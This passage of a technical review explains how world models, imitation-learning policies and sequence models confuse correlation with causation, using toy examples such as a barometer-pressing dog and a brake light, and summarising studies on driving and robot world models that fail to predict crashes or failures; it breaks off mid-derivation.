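The best policy is to wait for a genuine high reading and then go out without the coat. The dog waits one period on average, so this policy is worth 5.12 − 1 = 4.12. Dressing according to the first reading is worth the average of 5.12 and 1.84, or 3.48. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low gets 5.12 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 2.06. These figures leave out a small discount on later rewards, which does not change the ranking.

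### Two true regularities and a false plan

Suppose an engineer trains a world model on logs of many such walks, in which nobody pressed the button. The model learns that 82% of walks after a high reading are sunny. It correctly learns from other recordings, such as clips of people trying out barometers, that pressing the button makes the next reading high. No recording shows a walk after a press. The model's state contains the reading and the current weather, but not what caused the reading.

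A planner facing a low reading now runs the model forward and compares three plans.

| Plan at a low reading | Value in the model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then go out without a coat | 4.12 | −1 |
| Wait for a high reading, then go out without a coat | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Go out now with a coat | 1.84 | 1.84 |

The planner picks the worst of the three options. Both of the model's predictions are accurate on the data they were learned from, but the error appears only when the planner chains them. The first predicts a high reading, and the second assumes that the reading is high for the usual reasons.

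Random actions do not help here, although they would have fixed the FuzzyBear model. Even if the dogs in the log had decided by coin toss whether to go out and what to wear, 82% of their walks after an untouched high reading would have been sunny. The log gives the correct effect of going out without a coat, but it lacks walks that follow a press. The model also needs an input that distinguishes those walks from the others. Without that input, it averages pressed and untouched readings together. If pressed readings make up a share m of the high readings in the log, the model values going out at 5.12 × (1 − m), which is too low for an untouched reading and too high for a pressed one.

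### What two learning algorithms did

Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on the problem, ten times each. One was DQN, the deep Q-network from the masked Atari games, which learns the value of each action. The other was A2C, an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy directly with the help of estimated values. With the pressure hidden, A2C learned to wait in all ten runs and earned a mean reward of 4.15. DQN learned to press the button at a low reading in all ten runs and earned a mean of 2.05. These means are close to the expected rewards calculated above, 4.12 for waiting and 2.06 for pressing at a low reading.

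DQN had no general difficulty with the task. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, DQN learned to wait for high pressure in every run and earned 5.39, close to the 5.40 given by a hand calculation.

In a second experiment, the pressure stayed the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75. Low pressure therefore tended to last, so after a low reading and a press the probability of sun was only 0.34, and pressing and then going out without a coat was worth −3.56. DQN still pressed the button in all ten runs. It learned the same policy as before in eight runs and pressed even more often in the other two. Its mean reward was 0.87. A2C earned 3.58 by dressing according to the barometer, except that it waited when the barometer was low and the weather was fine.

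This toy problem does not test a planner with a model fit to passive data. Both algorithms interacted with the environment, so their data included the disappointing walks after a press, and neither had an explicit world model. The state also omitted whether the dog had just pressed the button.

That omission bears on Ashton's explanation of the result. DQN learns from a stored memory of past experience, and Ashton suggests that the memory mixes genuine and forced high readings because it does not keep the preceding action. Ashton also points to DQN's off-policy learning, meaning that it uses data from one policy to estimate the value of another. But a state without the button press is enough to make pressing look better than waiting. DQN keeps one value V for a high reading and one for a low reading, and it values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows:

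press: −1 + V(high)

wait: −1 + ½ V(high) + ½ V(low)

The agent prefers pressing whenever V(high) is greater than V(low), no matter how many forced readings are in the mixture. Ashton attributes A2C's success to learning only from data generated by its current policy. Another likely reason is that A2C usually sums the actual rewards over several steps, so the bad walk counts directly against the press before it.

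The memory may still explain why DQN didn't settle on the coat. Once a dog presses at every low reading, half of the high readings at which it goes out are forced. The average value of going out is then 2.56, which makes a press worth 1.56, less than the 1.84 for the coat. A learner that used only its recent experience should therefore have stopped pressing. Older records with fewer presses could have kept the average higher, which would support Ashton, but ending the training too early could have had the same effect.

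A direct test would be to add the last action to the state and leave the rest of DQN unchanged. DQN could then assign separate values to genuine and forced readings and learn to wait, even with its replay memory and off-policy updates. Ashton did not run this test, but suggested trying a recurrent network, which could keep a record of the press.

### The brake light

A version of this error occurs in imitation learning. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give an often-repeated hypothetical example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. A network learns to drive from video that shows the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it fails on the road. The same network trained with the dashboard masked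 learns to watch for pedestrians.

Training favours copying the light because doing so produces few errors on the logged data. Suppose a log has 1,000 frames in which the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. A policy that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it ends. That makes 20 errors, or 98% accuracy. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking.

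As with the barometer, the indicator loses its meaning once the agent controls it. The light in the log reflected the decision of a driver who had seen the pedestrian, but on the road it reflects only what the policy did a moment earlier. Unlike the dog, which presses the button because it expects a reward, a cloned policy has no goal and only repeats its previous action.

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. All policies reached almost zero error on held-out expert data, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

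The paper also reprints results from other researchers, who trained a driving policy in a realistic video game with and without the car's recent path as an input. The policy with the path predicted the expert's actions better (perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it drove about half as far (145 against 269). It also had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although that number varied widely.

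De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find which subset works by running the resulting policies or asking the expert about selected situations. In the control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. In Pong and one other game, the policy ended up as good as one that had never seen the number. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. Both methods need information beyond the original recordings, so a learner with only passive data can use neither.

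### Whether the problem is causal

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* attributes the failure to the wrong causal model. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes it to feedback instead. A policy's own actions affect what it sees next, so small errors lead it into situations that are rare in the expert's data, which is called covariate shift. The brake light example partly supports this explanation. The pedestrian is visible in the video, so the network has the information the driver used, and the 20 frames in which braking starts or stops show that the light is not the reason for braking. A learner that gave those frames enough weight could find the right rule.

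The paper acknowledges that an unobserved confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a precise example using a single choice of route, a one-step task that rules out feedback. Under the conditions of the demonstrations, two policies with the hidden bias score 0.721 and 0.688 against the expert's 0.750, differences small enough to be mistaken for evaluation noise. If the hidden factor changes at deployment, the learned rule is wrong, and reweighting the demonstrations can't correct it. Better coverage of rare moments can correct the brake-light error, but not an error learned from a driver's reaction to a siren that the recording left out.

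Later experiments mostly support the role of coverage. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on tasks that require memory, such as entering a seven-digit password whose earlier digits are no longer visible. From a policy's internal features, they could estimate how many buttons had been pressed accurately on the expert's demonstrations, but much less accurately on the robot's own attempts. The error was 7.2 times as large on the robot's attempts for policies that predicted 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as large for those that predicted 50.

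The researchers then trained the network to output the correct number of presses, which is exactly the information the policy needs. Accuracy rose on the expert's demonstrations but fell from 86% to 18% on the robot's own attempts, and the success rate dropped from 56% to 19%. The network had learned features that indicated the number of presses only in histories like the expert's. Giving the policy a few key frames, such as those in which a button goes down, worked better because these frames look much the same in an expert's attempt and a clumsy one.

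### What became of causal confusion

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named the tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem. Its method assumes that the previous action is the misleading feature, so it can learn from recordings alone, without trial runs. However, it handles only this one kind of confusion.

Newer policies don't always have this fault. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well each action could be predicted from the previous one, for both robot policies and human experts. Older policies, which output a single best action, were more predictable than the experts, as the copycat account implies. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, were much less predictable. They made too little use of the past,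 so hiding it from them would be the wrong remedy. Training them to reproduce their past actions as well as future ones improved their performance.

The problem persists, however. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and note that no specific fix has been shown to carry over to another instance. They added a small correction module to a large robot model and trained it on moments when a human operator took over. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the robot model alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials, and the correction raised this to 95%. As in the 2019 driving results, a seemingly useful input then made the system worse. When the module also received the action the robot model was about to take, success fell to 40%, below the level without any correction. Guo and colleagues prove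 that with this extra input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's entire action, which is too much for a small module with little data.

Some misleading features are outside the agent's control. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf sideways, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion mostly occurred with one background colour. In tests with the colour that went with sideways pulls, the robot often pulled sideways even when another book lay on top, making that book fall. It succeeded in only 44% of these trials. Finding the demonstrations responsible and rebalancing the data raised this to 84%. Rebalancing works here because the demonstrations include some of the unusual combinations of motion and colour. The barometer logs contain no walks after a press,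 so they can't be rebalanced in this way.

Another approach is to record what the expert looks at. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of people playing Atari games and driving in a simulator, and trained networks to attend to the same parts of the image. The method's gain over plain behavioural cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari and 76% larger in driving. The theory behind it assumes that experts do not look at irrelevant things, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true. Like logs of an agent's intentions, eye-tracking data cannot be added to old footage.

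### Inferring actions from unlabelled video

The recordings discussed so far include the actions, but most internet video does not. For such video, a latent action model infers a code for whatever happened between one frame and the next. An inverse model takes both frames and outputs a short code z, and a forward model reconstructs the second frame from only the first frame and z. Both are trained together to minimise the reconstruction error. Because z is too small to hold the whole second frame, it should contain only what changed, which researchers hope corresponds to the agent's action. The code can then serve as the action input of a world model or as a target for a policy to imitate. A small number of labelled examples is enough to translate codes into real actions.

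Nothing in this training tells the model which changes the agent caused. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified version in which both parts are linear and the next frame is

o′ = o + q + ε

where o is the current frame, q is the change due to the agent and ε is every other change. If both kinds of change are independent of the current frame, training is equivalent to principal component analysis of q + ε, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore captures the largest changes, whatever their source.

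Suppose the agent's position changes with variance 1, the background moves independently with variance 4, and the code is a single number. Encoding the agent leaves an error of 4, while encoding the background leaves an error of 1, so training to minimize error produces a code for the background. A longer code would hold both. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight dimensions for the agent's changes and eight for other changes. When the standard deviation of the other changes was half that of the agent's, the code captured the agent first. When it was twice as large, the code captured the other changes first, and no code length excluded them. Random noise spread evenly over the image did little harm.

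If a world model takes such a code as its action, a planner can choose codes that move the background. A driverless car's planner might choose a code that makes the van in front pull away, though the car has no control over the van. This resembles the dog's mistake, except that the dog had a real button to press. The studies below measure how well a policy performs when it learns from the codes by imitation, but they do not test planning.

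*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman et al., 2025) tests LAPO, the latent action model on which many later ones build, on four simulated walking and running tasks with moving video backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. LAPO did worse than ordinary imitation of the few labelled examples. The researchers changed its design in several ways, including making the code much larger and no longer reconstructing pixels. A linear readout could then recover the true actions from the codes with an eighth of the error, but the resulting policies were only about twice as good and still barely beat ordinary imitation. A large code contains the true action along with everything else that moved, and the policy has to imitate all of it.

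Using the labelled examples earlier, while the model was still learning its codes, helped most. With true actions for 2.5% of the data, performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44% of what a policy achieves with all the labels. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough to make the code represent the agent instead of the background. But when Nikulin and colleagues trained the model on simulated bodies different from the one it would control, the final policy was no better than one trained from scratch on the labels, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train robots on videos of people.

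The code can also be directed without labels. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) divides the scene into objects and learns codes from those. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, use an existing image segmentation model to mark the agent's pixels and count reconstruction errors only there, so encoding the background no longer reduces the error. They compared these approaches with LAPO and with a model that learns from true actions. In their results below, a score of 1 matches the expert.

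| Method | Movement tasks, plain | Movement tasks, distractors | Robot arm tasks, plain | Robot arm tasks, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Separate objects | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mask of the agent | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Some true actions | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Distractors reduced LAPO's score by about two thirds in the movement tasks and a quarter in the arm tasks. Separating objects solved the problem in the arm tasks but not in the movement tasks. The mask helped in both, even with quite inaccurate outlines, but using true actions still gave clearly better results in the movement tasks.

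These tests are probably easier than real video because their backgrounds were unrelated clips that played regardless of what the agent did. On a real street, the cars around a driver brake at the same red light, so their motion correlates with the driver's action. A mask would still keep the other cars out of the code, provided someone has specified which object the segmentation model should treat as the agent.

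Expert recordings also cause a problem even without distractors. When the first frame already reveals the action, the forward model can make its prediction without being given the action, much like the world models that learn to ignore actions. The code therefore need not contain the action. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulation that the code reveals less about the action as the recorded behaviour becomes more deterministic, and they recommend adding more exploratory data.

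## When the data lack failures and alternative actions

Expert recordings remain a problem even when every action is labeled, because experts who always respond to a situation the same way leave no record of other responses. Recorded failures are also scarce, because experts seldom fail and the people who assemble data sets often discard failures. Both problems persist without a hidden confounder, even when the model receives everything the driver or robot operator saw.

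### Two gaps in the records

As an example, a car approaches a junction where a van may pull out. The car crashes 20% of the time if it continues and 1% of the time if it brakes. Continuing earns 1 point for saving time, and a crash loses 20 points. The average score is therefore 1 − 0.20 × 20 = −3 for continuing and −0.01 × 20 = −0.2 for braking, so the car should brake.

Suppose every driver in the log brakes. The log then gives the correct 1% for braking but no figure for continuing, however many such drivers it contains. A network's prediction for continuing depends entirely on how it generalises from other situations.

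Now suppose instead that some drivers brake and others continue, but that a crash is only a fiftieth as likely as a safe passage to enter the data set. Let ρ stand for this ratio. If ρ is the same for both actions, Bayes' rule gives

odds(crash | a, recorded) = ρ × odds(crash | a)

The odds of a crash when continuing are 1 to 4 in the world but 1 to 200 in the data, so a model fit to the data predicts a crash 0.5% of the time instead of 20%. It predicts a crash 0.02% of the time when braking. The model still ranks the two actions correctly by risk, but it values continuing at 1 − 0.005 × 20 = 0.9 and braking at almost 0, so the planner chooses to continue. This is survivorship bias, the error of learning only from cases that survived. An engineer who knows ρ can correct it by giving each recorded crash fifty times the weight, unless the data contain no crashes.

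Real driving logs contain few failures or alternative actions. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), drivers and safety operators defuse most conflicts before they escalate, so dangerous actions seldom appear. Collisions are also too rare and too harmful to collect deliberately in large numbers.

### How a model can fit the data and ignore the action

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, express the lack of alternatives as a short proposition. Each record consists of a situation x, an action a and an outcome y. Suppose every recorded action is a function of the situation, a = π(x). Take any predictor f(x, a) and build from it a second predictor that receives only the situation, h(x) = f(x, π(x)). Then for every record i,

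h(x_i) = f(x_i, π(x_i)) = f(x_i, a_i)

The two predictors agree on every record, so they fit the data equally well. The proof does not depend on the form of the loss, so it covers predicted images as well as yes-or-no outcomes. More records from the same people will not distinguish the predictors, nor will a test on held-out records of their behaviour. At the junction where everyone brakes, f may correctly predict a 20% risk for continuing, while h predicts 1% whatever the planner proposes.

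The proposition does not show that a trained network will ignore the action. Xu and colleagues note that a network uses the same parameters for many situations, so what it learns where drivers did continue may carry over to the junction. People and policies that vary their behaviour may not satisfy the assumption at all. The proposition also allows h to be any function, and no two frames of video are exactly alike, so in a finite set of videos every action is a function of the frame, even if the driver tossed a coin. To exploit this, a predictor would have to memorise each toss, and it would fail on new records. The proposition therefore matters in practice when the situation also predicts the action in new records, as it usually does with experts.

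A second proposition in the same paper suggests a remedy. Suppose the data contain the same situation twice, once with an action that succeeded and once with an action that failed. A predictor that ignores the action must give both records the same probability of success, q. Its loss on the pair, −log q − log(1 − q), is smallest at q = 1/2, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A predictor that uses the action and predicts 0.9 for the success and 0.1 for the failure has a loss of only 0.21. Training therefore favours using the action, but only in proportion to the number of such pairs. If they make up a tenth of the records, ignoring the action adds at least 0.07 to the average loss.

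### Crashes that driving models leave out

Vista and GEM are driving models that generate video from a starting frame and the camera car's future path. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests them on 100 real crashes from a collection of dashcam videos. The researchers started each model about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact and gave it the camera car's actual path, but no information about how anyone else would move. Reviewers who did not know which model had produced a video then judged whether it showed a collision.

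When started half a second before the impact, Vista generated the collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. Both did worse from earlier starting points. Uncertainty about the distant future can hardly explain failing to predict a collision half a second away, when the other vehicle is often already visible.

The generated videos avoided the crash in four ways. Most often the camera car departed from its prescribed path, for example by stopping. In other videos the gap never closed, because both vehicles moved at the same speed or the whole scene froze. These two kinds accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes for each model. In the remaining videos, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished. In one scene, Vista made a van disappear as it crossed in front of the car. The departures from the path are especially bad for planning, since a planner evaluating the option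 to drive on receives a prediction of what happens if the car stops.

The researchers then trained a "neutral" world model on routine driving from nuScenes, a standard data set, together with 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 uneventful clips from the accident collection. The training loss gave extra weight to the parts of the image containing other road users. From half a second before the impact, this model generated the collision in 86% of the test scenes.

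Part of the neutral model's lead may come from familiarity with the footage, because it had trained on other clips from the collection that supplied the test crashes. But it has not simply learned that dashcam accident footage ends in a crash. On 50 uneventful clips from the same collection, it generated a collision in four (8%), compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. With so few clips, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. Real crashes are so rare that even a 1% rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones in everyday driving.

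Adding crashes can bias a model in the other direction, towards overestimating risk. After the researchers repeated the clips with turns to balance the manoeuvres, 41% of the training clips showed a crash. The formula for the odds also holds when ρ is above 1. If crashes are 50 times as likely as safe passages to enter the data, a situation with a true risk of 1% appears to have a risk of 34%. This does little harm where the scene makes the outcome obvious, but it should make the model too cautious in ambiguous scenes.

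### From better predictions to better choices

To find out whether the neutral model also leads to better decisions, the researchers had it compare pairs of candidate paths. The model generated a video for each path, an object detector located the other road users in it, and a formula scored the result:

R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

T measures how long the car keeps a safe distance, P measures progress, and C measures comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1. S is 1 unless the car comes within half a metre of someone. If it does, S is at most 0.5, and the earlier this happens, the lower S is.

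One test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes for safety and progress. The researchers picked 200 scenes in which one of two driving policies scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Using Vista's videos to choose between the two policies' paths gave an average score of 0.637, and using the neutral model's videos gave 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959. These averages imply that the better path was chosen in roughly 58% to 66% of the scenes with Vista and 77% to 82% with the neutral model. Because the scenes were selected for large gaps between the two policies, the scores do not show how much the neutral model would help in ordinary traffic.

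The other test used a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six trials, a human drove slowly along a closed route while someone pulled the dummy across the van's path. The researchers took five frames from before each crossing and five from the driver's response, and counted the driver's choice as correct. Before the crossing, Vista chose to continue in all 30 frames. Once the dummy was crossing, it chose to brake in only 9 of 30, because the dummy often stayed at a constant distance from the van in the videos it generated. The neutral model chose correctly in 27 of the 30 frames before the crossing and in all 30 afterwards. In all three errors, it chose to brake in the last frame before the dummy moved, as one would expect of a model trained on too many crashes.

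Accident videos show failures but not alternative actions, since each one records a single path and its result. A model could learn from them which scenes are dangerous and still ignore the path. The scoring formula might hide this flaw, because when the model predicts a conflict on the van's present course, P gives slower paths higher scores whatever the other videos show. One published example shows that the neutral model does use the path. From the same frame, it scored continuing at 0.06 and braking at 0.98, and a score above 0.5 is possible only if the braking video contained no near contact. Vista scored continuing at 0.75 and braking at 0.59 for that frame.

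The neutral model chose among recorded frames and never controlled the van. It needs about 23 seconds to generate one 25-frame video, which is far too slow to use on the road.

### Bad driving from a simulator

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) use simulated driving to supply alternative actions that are missing from real driving data. They let one agent drive well in CARLA, a driving simulator, and had another pick its steering and speed at random, so that it left the road and hit things. They added the resulting 88,000 clips to about four million clips of real driving. Simulated images alone would transfer poorly to real streets, so the model learns what the world looks like from real video and learns the consequences of bad steering from the simulator.

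The simulated clips made up only about 2% of the data, but they improved control noticeably. The researchers measured the difference between the requested path and the path visible in the generated video, using real scenes from a data set the model had not trained on. The difference was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without the clips and 0.86 with them. Real footage scores 0.58, so the clips closed about half of the gap between ReSim and real footage. Experts had driven the paths requested in this test. Dangerous paths have no real footage for comparison, so the evidence for them is that human viewers preferred ReSim's videos, both for realism and for how well they followed the requested path.

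Yang and colleagues also had the model choose between two driving policies in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. A second network scored the videos.

| Method of choosing | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Always the first policy | 47.7 |
| Always the second policy | 47.2 |
| Vista, with its own scoring method | 59.2 |
| Averaging the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
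| ReSim with simulated clips | 74.1 |
| Always the better policy | 94.2 |

Vista's guidance was worse than averaging the two paths, which requires no world model. Removing the simulated clips lowered ReSim's score by 4.4 points, a modest share of its lead over the single policies. The simulated failures probably contribute more than that, because the scoring network had learned from CARLA with or without those clips.

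### Measuring optimism in robot models

Robot data sets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and models trained on them tend to predict that a task will succeed whatever the robot does. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) defines a model's optimism as the share of failing action sequences for which it generates a success. It creates the failing sequences by altering successful ones in one of six ways: weakening the grip, releasing too early, letting the object slip on the way, shaking the arm, tilting the wrist or overshooting the object. The benchmark reports failure preservation, which is 100% minus the optimism.

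Across twelve model configurations, failure preservation ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%. Additional training on successful demonstrations raised the share of ordinary tasks completed by DreamDojo, a robot model with two billion parameters, from 14% to 92%, but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger version, with 14 billion parameters, did worse, preserving only 12.8% of failures both before and after the additional training.

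The scores come from an automatic judge that compares late frames of the normal and altered videos and counts the prediction as optimistic if the object ends up in much the same state in both. A model that generates garbled video can therefore appear to preserve failures. Yang and colleagues raise this concern about Wan 2.1, a general video generator that later received the highest score. Models that take text instead of motor commands also have an easier test because their instructions describe the mistake, for example that the robot lets go of the apple before reaching the crate.

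A more basic problem is that MiraBench assumes on physical grounds that the altered actions fail, but nobody carried them out. When Xu and colleagues later ran the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, only 484 of 1,680 attempts failed, and fewer than half failed even with the strongest alterations they tried. Their robot, tasks and settings were different, so these numbers do not give MiraBench's error rate, but they suggest that some of the predictions it counts as optimistic may be correct.

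### Replaying demonstrations with altered actions

CureWM, a method from Xu and colleagues, uses such executed alterations as training data. It starts from a successful demonstration, keeps the actions unchanged up to a chosen moment, and then applies one of the six alterations at several strengths. A simulator or a real robot carries out each altered sequence from the original starting position, and the researchers record what happens. They add both failures and successes to the original data and continue training an existing model with its original loss. The resulting data approximate the pairs in the second proposition, in which different actions in the same situation have different outcomes.

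The main experiments used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value for how well an attempt will go, on a set of simulated tabletop tasks called LIBERO. Although the original 2,000 training records included 300 failures, the model gave 79% of the failing altered sequences a value above 0.5, which the researchers count as predicting success. After longer training on the original data, the figure was 80%.

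CureWM added 242 failures and 580 successes from one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, to the original training data. The table compares CureWM with equally long training on the original data alone. The value gap is the average value of successful sequences minus that of failing ones. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. False alarms are successes with a value of 0.5 or less.

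| Tasks | Optimism | Value gap | Ranking score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99% → 99% |

The Goal figures come from the best of four training runs, whose optimism ranged from 30% to 43%. Before the repair, the model could not distinguish success from failure on any of the four groups. Afterwards, it distinguished them fairly well on the tasks that had supplied the replays and somewhat on two other groups, but remained at chance on LIBERO-10.

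A model trained on altered actions might learn to recognise the alteration instead of its consequences. It would then treat a tilted wrist as a sign of failure, much as the barometer reading was a sign of sun. False alarms for tilted wrists rose from 35% to 68%, which suggests that some of this happened. But it can't explain all of the improvement, because the average ranking score still rose from 0.54 to 0.71 when the researchers compared only sequences with the same alteration at the same strength. The score improved mainly for weak grips, early releases and tilted wrists, and did not improve for shaking or overshooting.

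### Altered demonstrations against ordinary failures

Collecting failures from a robot's own policy would be simpler than creating them by altering demonstrations. To compare the two sources, Xu and colleagues ran the policy 8,000 times and obtained 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same number from each task. Both models also received the same 580 successful replays and trained for the same number of steps.

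| Added failures | Optimism | Average value of failing sequences | Average value of successful sequences | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data only) | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 from the policy | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 from altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The altered demonstrations produced a value gap nearly nine times as large. This fits the second proposition, because the policy's failures had no closely matching successes. For 69 of them, the researchers had a success from the same starting position, but the actions differed from the first step in every case. However, the test also used altered demonstrations, which gave the model trained on them an advantage. The two training sets also differed in the kinds and timing of failures. So the experiment does not establish that the shared beginnings caused the difference,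 or that a policy's own failures are poor training data in general.

### Tests on a real arm and the effect on control

The researchers repeated the repair with a video model, Ctrl-World, and a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They counted a generated video as optimistic if its last images were closer, in the model's compressed representation, to a recording of the successful attempt than to one of the failure. For 30 failing sequences over two rounds, a model trained only on successes generated 27 optimistic videos and the repaired model generated 10. Three people judged the first-round videos without knowing which model had made each one. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 of 15 videos from the model before repair and in none from the repaired model.

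These tests separate success from failure less strictly than the simulated ones, because weak grips, early releases and slips always failed on the real arm at the strengths tested. A model could therefore have predicted these failures just by recognising the alteration. Repairing a model on the cup also did not help it predict failures in a second task, picking up a cube, although repairing it on the cube did.

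Better predictions did not reliably produce better control. On LIBERO, the robot succeeded in 96.6% of attempts after the repair and 96.8% after equally long training on the original data. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, a repair based on grasping tasks reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, though longer training brought it back to 26. Cosmos Policy uses the same network to predict and to produce the robot's actions, so training on failed replays can teach it to act badly. Excluding the failed actions from the part of the loss that trains actions raised drawer successes only to 20. The most important use for planning is choosing among several proposed actions by their predicted values, and this brought no statistically established benefit.

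### Why lower optimism is not proof of repair

A model that predicts failure for every action has no optimism, but it is useless for choosing between actions. The problem is harder to notice in less extreme cases. Suppose a model gives a failing action a value of 0.60 and a working one 0.55. Subtracting 0.2 from every value brings the failing action below the 0.5 threshold, so the measured optimism disappears. The planner still picks the failing action because it chooses the highest value, even when that value is below 0.5.

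The 2.5% optimism on LIBERO-10 is of this kind. The model gave almost every attempt there a value below 0.5, including 99% of the successes, probably because the tasks are long. The training target for a success shrinks by 1% for each remaining step, so it is below 0.5 whenever more than 69 steps are left.

The policy's own failures had a similar effect in the matched comparison. They reduced optimism by 12 percentage points, but the average value fell by 0.049 for failing sequences and 0.038 for successful ones, so more than three quarters of the drop for failing sequences was a general lowering of values. With failures from altered demonstrations, the average value fell by 0.131 for failing sequences and 0.010 for successful ones.

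Xu and colleagues also produced the error deliberately by labelling every altered replay as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the failures in the training data fell to 10%, below the 17% reached with correct labels. But the model had become worse. It gave successful training sequences an average value of only 0.15, and its value gap on new sequences was 0.10 instead of 0.28. So somebody has to carry out the altered actions and check the results. Pessimism, which lowers the value of actions the model is uncertain about, can be a sensible precaution, but it does not teach the model which actions fail.

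### Training on altered actions without carrying them out

Executing every altered action is slow, and on real robots it can break things. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this by judging only the generated video. They shifted the end point of a recorded arm movement, computed the joint motions that lead there, and had the world model generate a video of the result. No recording of the true outcome exists, but some errors are visible without one, such as an object that rises with the gripper after the gripper has missed it. People marked such defects in a large collection of generated videos, and the researchers trained a second network to detect them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the world model for videos in which that network found few defects.

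Three annotators checked videos of 160 altered movements. By majority vote, the share with an implausible interaction between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%, and the share with a defective object fell from 32% to 3%. People made these judgements, so the improvement can't come merely from videos that fool the second network. The best rival model, GE-Sim 2.0, had 12 implausible interactions, compared with DreamTrue's 10.

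A low defect rate shows that the videos are plausible, but not that they are correct. A defect-free video of a near miss earns the full reward even if the gripper would really have caught the object. The model could lower its defect rate by generating failures that are easy to render.

Li and colleagues therefore also compared DreamTrue's predictions with known outcomes in a simulator. They took 240 action sequences from four robot policies, covering three two-armed tasks at two levels of difficulty, and had people judge from the generated videos which attempts succeeded. For each combination of policy, task and difficulty, they compared the resulting success rate with the simulator's. The average error was 7.1 percentage points, against 12.9 for a baseline model that often generated successes after failed grasps. DreamTrue's overall bias was close to zero, so reducing false successes had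 not made it overpredict failure in general. However, each success rate is based on only about ten sequences, and a false success cancels out a false failure in the same group.

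## When a sequence model treats its own actions as evidence

In most of the examples so far, a planner compared actions in a separate world model. A sequence model can both model the world and choose actions. It learns the joint distribution of the actions and observations in a set of recordings, treating each recording as one stream. To act, it samples the next action from its own predictions, adds it to the stream and continues. This is how language models write text and how some robot models produce movements.

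*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) showed that this procedure can fail even when the model predicts the people in the recordings perfectly. A person's action is often evidence of something the person knew. An action sampled from the model carries no such information, but the model processes it as if a person had taken it. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error self-delusion.

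### The prize-or-frog problem

A prize is in one of two boxes, with equal probability, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

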